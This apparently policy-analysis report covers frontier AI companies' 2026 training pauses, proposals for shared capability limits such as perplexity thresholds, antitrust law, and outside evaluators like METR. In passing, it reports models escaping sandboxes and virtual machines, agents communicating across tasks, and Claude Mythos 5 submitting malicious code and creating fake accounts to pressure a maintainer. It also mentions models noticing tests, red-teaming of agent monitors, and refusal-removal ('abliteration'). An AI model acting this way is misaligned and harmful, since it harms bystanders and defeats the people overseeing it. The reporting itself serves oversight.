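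That took four weeks. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had used its strongest models to attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including ways to break out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to be sealed), new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. The company also disclosed a flaw in widely used software.

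Abandoning a training run wastes the computing power already used on it, and four weeks is a long time in this industry. But ChatGPT and the service for programmers kept running, so OpenAI still had income. The company could also use its idle training computers to serve customers or to run the attacks on its own defences.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It had just had to warn federal agencies about its agents, and legislators were pressing the companies to slow down. Another escape in October might have harmed it far more than losing a month of training, so even a company that cared only about money might have paused. But OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than earlier ones, and its monitoring had worked. It could have closed the gap in the filter and continued the same run. Its decision to stop instead is some evidence that it was more cautious than the publicity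 required.

Outsiders could confirm only parts of the story. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had obtained non-public information, and the makers of the flawed software could check OpenAI's discovery. Outsiders couldn't check that the training computers had stopped, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough.

No rival seems to have stopped because OpenAI did. Anthropic suspended some non-essential training and froze some of its training environments, but in response to its own accidents. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models escaped from a sandbox, 北京商报 reports. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Donald Trump told reporters that America was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay there.

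### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, before the company trains it to be useful and safe. Anthropic meant to use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

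The company announced several other steps at the same time:

- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior leads, from building stronger models to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months.
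- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it.

As far as anyone knows, no accident prompted Anthropic's training delay. Amodei said the company acted before any incident or credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In that respect, the delay is better evidence of conviction than OpenAI's pause. Amodei had also recommended in September that everyone slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), so the delay put his own advice into practice.

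Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months means three, Anthropic would give up about half of a typical lead. If it was level with its closest rival, it would fall six weeks behind. Based on the earlier rough estimate that a three-month delay would cost $2 billion to $8 billion, six weeks would cost Anthropic $1 billion to $4 billion in sales. Most of that loss would come later in 2027, when the new model would have been on sale.

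The real delay will be shorter than six weeks, however, because Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research. Amodei conceded in a footnote that this research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

The delay seems to postpone dangerous AI by even less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which putting off pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even twice that would be less than a week.

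The 14-day wait drew less attention and may matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but comparing them is still useful because both come from the same forecasting model. The wait delays the use of each new AI model to help build the next one, which slows the process that speeds up everything else. Starting one training run late has little effect on that process.

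Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to slow the technology. But Lifland's figures measure only delay and leave out what Anthropic does with the time. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If that work prevents the theft of the next model, the six weeks will have done far more good than delaying the technology by two or three days.

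Some readers suspected that the sacrifice wasn't real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out from an essay. Another reader replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be outrageous enough for somebody at Anthropic to expose it. That is reasonable, because many employees must know whether a training run was due to start in November, but the argument is weaker if the schedule was already vague.

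Another possible explanation, that Amodei was trying to attract buyers to the flotation, can't be right, because Anthropic's shares had already been trading for 11 days when he published his essay. He may have been thinking of Congress, which changes hands in January. In the same essay he asked it to regulate the whole industry, and a company that has already slowed down is more persuasive when it asks for a law that would slow its rivals.

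A shortage of computers could also make a delay easier to bear, but it wouldn't explain taking more than 100 people off the core teams. Those people are scarce, and their absence will slow Anthropic's work even if it has all the computers it needs. Filters against misuse mostly protect people who aren't Anthropic's customers, so a company interested only in sales would be tempted to launch without them. That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic paused the releases only because a model without good filters is an unfinished product.

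Anthropic might also have had time to spare. Its released models were about level with its rivals', which suggests that it didn't, but nobody outside the company knows how its internal models compare. Another commenter on LessWrong said that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, a six-week delay would have left Anthropic in roughly the same position relative to OpenAI as if neither company had stopped.

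Google showed no sign of joining in. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improving AI for the latest leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI's abilities on the same day as the essay, but proposing limits for everyone is a smaller sacrifice than accepting a delay of its own.

### Would a real pause work as an alarm?

Some people who want AI development to slow down argue that one leading company could help by stopping alone. The usual objection is that its rivals would carry on, but they answer that this overlooks how everyone else would react. Companies almost never stop improving their most profitable product unless a court, a regulator or a scandal makes them. If a leading AI company chose to stop indefinitely, and lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value, its warnings would be hard to dismiss as hype. Legislators would hold hearings,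 other governments would want to know what the company had found, and employees at rival companies would ask why they were still going. On this view, a pause would convince people only if it were very expensive for the company.

A similar idea applies between countries. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious. He then wants America to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want America to resume as slowly as it could without losing.

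The argument is weakest on what people would learn from a pause. A huge sacrifice shows that a company believes what it says, but not that it is right. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman without giving reasons that staff and investors could accept, and had to reinstate him. To persuade a sceptical government, a company would probably have to show that its newest model was dangerous, that its usual remedies had failed, and that its rivals would meet the same problem. It might not have such evidence, and publishing some of it could help others build a dangerous model.

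People could also see the pause as an attempt at regulatory capture, especially if the company stopped while ahead and then lobbied for strict rules. Losing a great deal of money is good evidence against this at first, but weaker evidence if the rules arrive and the company's value recovers.

A company that stopped building AI and was ignored could also lose researchers to rivals that were still building, and falling revenue would leave it with fewer computers for safety research. It would then have less influence over the next warning. Amodei opposes stopping, so Anthropic is unlikely to do it unless its leaders change their minds about whether AI can be built safely.

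The pauses of 2026 were far too small to test whether a pause can serve as an alarm, but they suggest what an alarm would need. OpenAI could point to a specific accident, with times and technical details, but its pause looked like a repair. Anthropic delayed voluntarily, but had no alarming discovery to report. Trump was unmoved by OpenAI's pause, and the company has said it expects to "hit pause" again. If short pauses become routine, a later one may have to be much longer before anyone takes it as a warning.

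### Weeks, not years

| Sacrifice | How long it lasted | Promised beforehand? | Could outsiders confirm it? | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | No end date | Yes | Yes, the Pentagon announced the penalty | No, OpenAI made a deal |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | About two months | No specific promise | The restriction yes, its cost no | OpenAI slowed Astra in August, under its own framework |
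| OpenAI pauses frontier training in September | Four weeks | No specific promise | The accidents partly, the pause no | Anthropic suspended some training after its own accidents |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, still under way | No | Not from public evidence | Not by early December |

When the companies held back their models, they did so for weeks or a couple of months. That is less than the few months that usually separate the leaders, so none of them seriously risked falling behind. The companies haven't shown that they would keep waiting once a rival had caught up, which Anthropic's old promise might have required.

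Most of these decisions also depended on circumstances that may not last, such as a lead over competitors, a shortage of computers or a rival's recent setback. Mowshowitz sees the same unevenness in Anthropic's wider record, where he thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Such voluntary restraint is a fair sign that the people in charge give safety some weight. But a government can't plan around it, because nobody knows beforehand when a company will stop or for how long.

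The closest thing to mutual restraint came in the autumn, when OpenAI lost at least four weeks and Anthropic then gave up at least six. Neither company said it was responding to the other, and the timing may have been a coincidence. If each noticed that the other had slowed and felt safer doing the same, that would be the first sign of the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Such pacing would be fragile, because Google was still improving Gemini and either company could decide in January that it had waited long enough.

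## Could the leading companies hold one another to shared limits?

A company that slows down alone falls behind rivals that don't, so several AI leaders now want to promise restraint together. By early December 2026, six companies had signed a White House accord on safety checks, and OpenAI had proposed common limits on how capable AI may become, but the companies hadn't agreed on an actual limit. American law is also an obstacle, because it generally treats a deal between rivals to hold back their products as a conspiracy against their customers.

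### What makes a mutual promise hold

The invented company described earlier would lose $600 million by delaying a model and could expect to lose $300 million by breaking its promise to delay. Suppose $450 million of the $600 million is business that rivals would take while it waited. If the rivals wait too, the delay costs only $150 million, and the company would lose less by keeping its word.

But the company may also be tempted to release its model while its rivals hold back, because it might take $450 million of business from them. Giving up that gain brings the cost of keeping the promise back to $600 million, the same as if the rivals had made no promises. If the rivals notice the release and answer with their own models within weeks, the company might take only $100 million from them. Keeping the promise then costs $250 million, which is less than the $300 million it could expect to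 lose by breaking it.

Cartels have the same difficulty. George Stigler argued in "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) that companies conspiring to keep prices high depend on being able to catch one another cheating. In the 1990s, five makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, solved this by giving each company a yearly sales quota. Each reported its monthly sales to one member, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs. The scheme worked until it came out that one executive had been recording the meetings for the FBI.

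The lysine makers had a common measure, a way to spot breaches and a penalty. AI companies have nothing as easy to count as tonnes of lysine, and much of what they would need to watch happens inside rivals' internal models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can collapse if internal AI models stay hidden for long enough. The obvious penalty for cheating is for everyone to start racing again, which would bring back the danger the companies were trying to avoid. They might hesitate to do that, and a company that expects them to hesitate has less to fear from cheating. A milder penalty, closer to the lysine makers' repurchases, would be to make a company that exceeded a limit stop work until the limit had risen to its level.

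### From a workers' letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, 1,134 AI workers, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) treats the letter as a forerunner of the later proposals. The letter could also help with enforcement, because a company that secretly broke a shared limit would have to hide it from employees who had asked for one.

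Amodei published his essay on September 12, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed. Companies would bring in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to get authoritarian governments to join.

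Altman and Elon Musk agreed within days that development needed to slow down, and Google also endorsed a possible pause. Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That plan was easy to accept because a company can carry it out alone. The executives didn't settle how much to slow down, when to start or how to tell whether a rival had complied.

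On September 29 President Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed alongside him, as did Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The text itself fills one page under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company should set up four layers of control:

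- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they behave, during training and afterwards. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

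The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it, so a company could follow all of them and still race. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so rivals don't learn whether the company is keeping its word. The accord is therefore closer to six separate promises than to a mutual one. It may still improve each company's conduct. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If an independent board committee had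 heard those warnings, it might have made the executives act.

The signers and their allies understood the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank usually hostile to regulation, considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left important questions open. The regular meetings may be the most useful part, because the companies can use them to negotiate a limit, and Altman has already suggested discussing one there.

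Six weeks later, on November 9, the heads of nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents. Google, Meta, xAI and the American government didn't sign the Paris Declaration, and no Chinese developer signed either document.

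The signers in Paris also set no limit on capability, but they promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so that people can compare them. Developers promised to have a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Both promises would help companies that wanted to check and enforce a limit. The signers also committed to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents, by strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a new one would help.

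### OpenAI proposes a limit

On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further and asked AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also proposed that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each new threshold.

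OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, and it cites its training pause in September as an example of what a company loses by being cautious. At a conference that autumn, Altman also said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI keeps some safeguards unconditionally and asks for agreement only on speed. But OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax some safeguards when a rival lacks them, so the company hasn't fully followed Altman's advice.

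To set a shared limit, companies need a way to measure their models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The higher the probability it gives to the token that comes next, the lower its perplexity.

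Suppose a text begins "The kettle is" and continues "on the stove now". Two invented models give these probabilities to the words that actually follow:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| on | 50% | 80% |
| the | 50% | 80% |
| stove | 25% | 50% |
| now | 25% | 50% |
| **Perplexity** | 2.83 | 1.58 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 1.04 | 0.46 |

The perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities. Model A's score of 2.83 means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely words each time. A perfect model would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, for which a perfect score is 0.

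Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores for the first time. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the right token rose from about 37% to at least 45%. Over the course of this seemingly small improvement, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and results on open problems in mathematics.

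An advantage of basing limits on perplexity is that developers can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has finished building a dangerous model. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it much better than limiting computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. By publishing the scores, OpenAI revealed more about its progress to competitors. Pachocki accepted that drawback because he considered shared safety measures urgent.

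### How companies could get around it

After pretraining, companies use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. These methods can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. If the industry had adopted a limit in 2023 that was slightly better than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have released nearly everything it built until late 2025.

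Pretraining has since sped up again, with a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have then. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a related objection on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could move its researchers and computers to later stages of training. Kaplan didn't reject the whole idea, and he published Anthropic's figures, as Mowshowitz had urged four days earlier, and offered to work on better measures.

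Comparing companies is also difficult because log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies cut text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total score of 200 for a page of text, the one that cuts the page into 200 tokens scores 1.0 and the one that cuts it into 250 scores 0.8. That difference is about as large as the whole improvement OpenAI reported. The companies could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

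The companies would find it harder to agree on a test text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. Rivals can't repeat the test without seeing that code. If OpenAI shared it, they could train on it to inflate their scores, or avoid training on similar code to stay below a limit. Someone outside the companies would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test. OpenAI also had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores explains the shape of its graph.

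Kaplan is right that perplexity alone isn't enough to set a limit. Pachocki doesn't claim that it is, and writes of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Adding tests of hacking, biology and automated research would make a limit harder to evade. But it would also give companies more to argue about when one seemed to have crossed the limit, and a mutual promise works best when everyone can recognise a breach.

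Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that cheated. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, though a published measure gives the companies something definite to negotiate over.

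### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Fixing prices and jointly limiting output are the clearest violations, because customers pay more for less. If five AI companies agreed to hold back their new models for six months, customers would have to keep using the old ones, and the companies would have less pressure to cut prices. The companies could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times what they had lost.

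Good intentions may not make an agreement between rivals legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public and left that question to Congress. Courts have reason to be suspicious of rivals who want to slow a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by agreeing not to. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's essay on limits, Altman and Brockman themselves praise competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

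AI companies can still work together to publish safety research, develop common tests and warn one another about attacks, provided they don't use their meetings to discuss prices or product plans. Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits to customers against any harm to competition. Companies can also lobby jointly for a law that would slow them all down, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. And any company can pause on its own. A shared ceiling on capability is legally riskier than any of these because it most resembles a limit on output.

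Trump's signature on the accord doesn't remove that risk. When oil companies argued in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials had known about and tolerated their price-fixing, the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but it can't stop their customers from suing.

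On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, they will have to prove that the companies actually agreed with one another, and similar public statements aren't enough to prove that. The companies' later conduct is weak evidence of an agreement, since OpenAI paused after an accident, Anthropic delayed its training two months later, and Google carried on improving Gemini.

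The companies can defend a vague promise in court because it commits them to little. A shared numerical limit, backed by inspections and a penalty, would be far more credible, but it would also give a plaintiff written proof of an agreement.

Amodei has asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about most safety work, including everything a company does alone. His claim would be much weaker if he meant that rivals could agree to stop training without antitrust risk. Even Amodei's waiver might not be enough, since it might allow companies to discuss a limit without allowing them to enforce it.

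The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for common tests and for sharing news of incidents, where companies mainly need to know what they may discuss. A joint pause would need stronger protection because guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Companies could use an exemption to protect their profits, so any exemption should at least exclude prices, expire after a fixed time and let officials attend the meetings.

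An existing law may be able to protect companies from antitrust claims if they agree on shared limits. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government have a defence against such claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But an agreement has to serve national defence, and the president, who would have to approve it, has rejected slowing down AI development.

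Congress could also impose a limit itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It hasn't become law. If it did, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies would be stopping to comply with the law rather than by agreement with one another.

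### What about everyone who hasn't signed?

An agreement between American companies would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up. Suppose the American leaders slowed to half their present speed while Chinese companies kept theirs. A lead of four months, roughly the recent gap between the best closed and open models, would disappear in eight months. It would last longer if Chinese companies depend on learning from American models, but the leaders would still face growing pressure to speed up again.

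Amodei describes possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through an international standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but they can't show how capable an internal model is, so each government would have to let the other's inspectors in or trust its word.

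Data centres are easier to count than capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty covering any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. OpenAI was using about 100,000 times that much at the end of 2025. A technical body would track the chips, and a council initially made up of America and China would approve inspections. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the draft sets a numerical threshold and provides for inspectors. But the council would have to decide unanimously, which seems to let either government block an inspection of its own data centres.

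The Chinese companies Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the voluntary Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a framework. Their agreement to a limit would therefore mean little without some way to check compliance, and the same is true of American companies. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

Open-weight developers pose another problem even when they sign. Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, joined the Paris Declaration. With the other developers, they acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but they didn't promise to withhold any model because of it. A shared limit could require them to test a model before publishing its weights. Testing first matters more for them than for other developers because they can't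 recall published weights.

Newcomers are less of a threat in the short run, because a company needs enormous sums to reach the frontier. But a limit would make it easier for a newcomer to catch up, and some of the leaders' researchers might leave to start a company that hadn't signed. The signers could try to prevent this through their suppliers. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, could in principle refuse to sell chips to anyone who rejected a limit. But if it did so by agreement with the other signers, the newcomer could sue them for an illegal boycott.

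## Who outside the companies can check what they do?

Most of what the public knows about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Outside testers, employees and accident victims add to it, but the companies control much of what these people can see or repeat. Companies therefore have a good deal of influence over whether anyone catches them breaking a promise.

### What the companies publish

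A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests run on the model and their results. Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing things in these cards. Anthropic's critics, for example, learned about the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5 from the model's system card. But the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, and its staff may have been using the model for months before the card appears.

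Anthropic's Risk Reports go further, because they cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to carry on. The company has to disclose every cut in the public version and tries to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees see the uncut version, so one of them could object if the public version misled readers.

Cuts to the public version of Anthropic's August report hid how close the company thought it was to its threshold for automated research, a doubled pace of progress. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under 2 and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic also thought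 its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public learned about the private estimate in November because METR had read the private version.

Anthropic's policy did not automatically require an outside review of that report. The company must commission one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the report's public version also omits too much for readers to judge. The board, the trust or either of two executives can decide that a report omits too much. But only Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and until November 10 it held that none had.

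The voluntary reviews have been useful anyway. In May METR (2026) examined the February Risk Report's claims about automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic was free to ignore these criticisms. About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right. Williams and Freund concluded in March that Anthropic would in effect be assessing its own work.

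### Testing from outside

Outside testers sometimes publish results that make a company look bad. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had switched off the safeguards against hacking and left the model connected to the internet, so ordinary customers were using a safer version.

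Britain set up the institute in 2023 without legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill. The American government has a similar centre, but the National Cyber Director has asked it to stop publishing its assessments. Both also face the problem that a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. In the British replays, newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often stated that they were being tested.

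Private evaluators also need the companies' cooperation, because without it they can test only what the public already has. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on how well models work unsupervised, and METR wrote twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download.

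Outside reviewers can't tell from access alone whether a company is telling the truth. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers acknowledged that they took many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that their methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

METR has since been able to test some claims directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In the autumn, another METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that they found new weaknesses both times. Companies learn about many accidents from these monitors,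 so weaknesses in them affect every other kind of evidence.

The companies' secrecy also makes the evaluators' own thinking worse. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how, for months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the Frontier Risk Report. Once the companies had finished their redactions and more people could join the discussion, the newcomers raised many new considerations.

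### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to get access like an employee's. Six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

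According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can make METR remove confidential details. A study METR published on November 5 shows how much that can matter. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving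 Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did most of this work before the October announcement. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and including other developers' models in the calculation lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers can do little to judge which figure is right, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explains in the report that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

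Anthropic had a respectable reason for the cuts, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would help its rivals go faster too. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It could therefore print a table showing the public which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

On the same day, METR published its doubts about whether the July models were still below the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. We can't tell whether METR influenced that decision, but Anthropic would have found it more awkward to deny crossing the threshold just after an outsider with access to its data had said this was plausible.

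### Are the evaluators independent?

The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a real check because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

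Others distrust the whole field. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models, and take money from funders focused on human extinction. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator lenient, while donors who fear extinction might make it alarmist. A rival company might object simply because it doesn't want Anthropic's friends reading its secrets.

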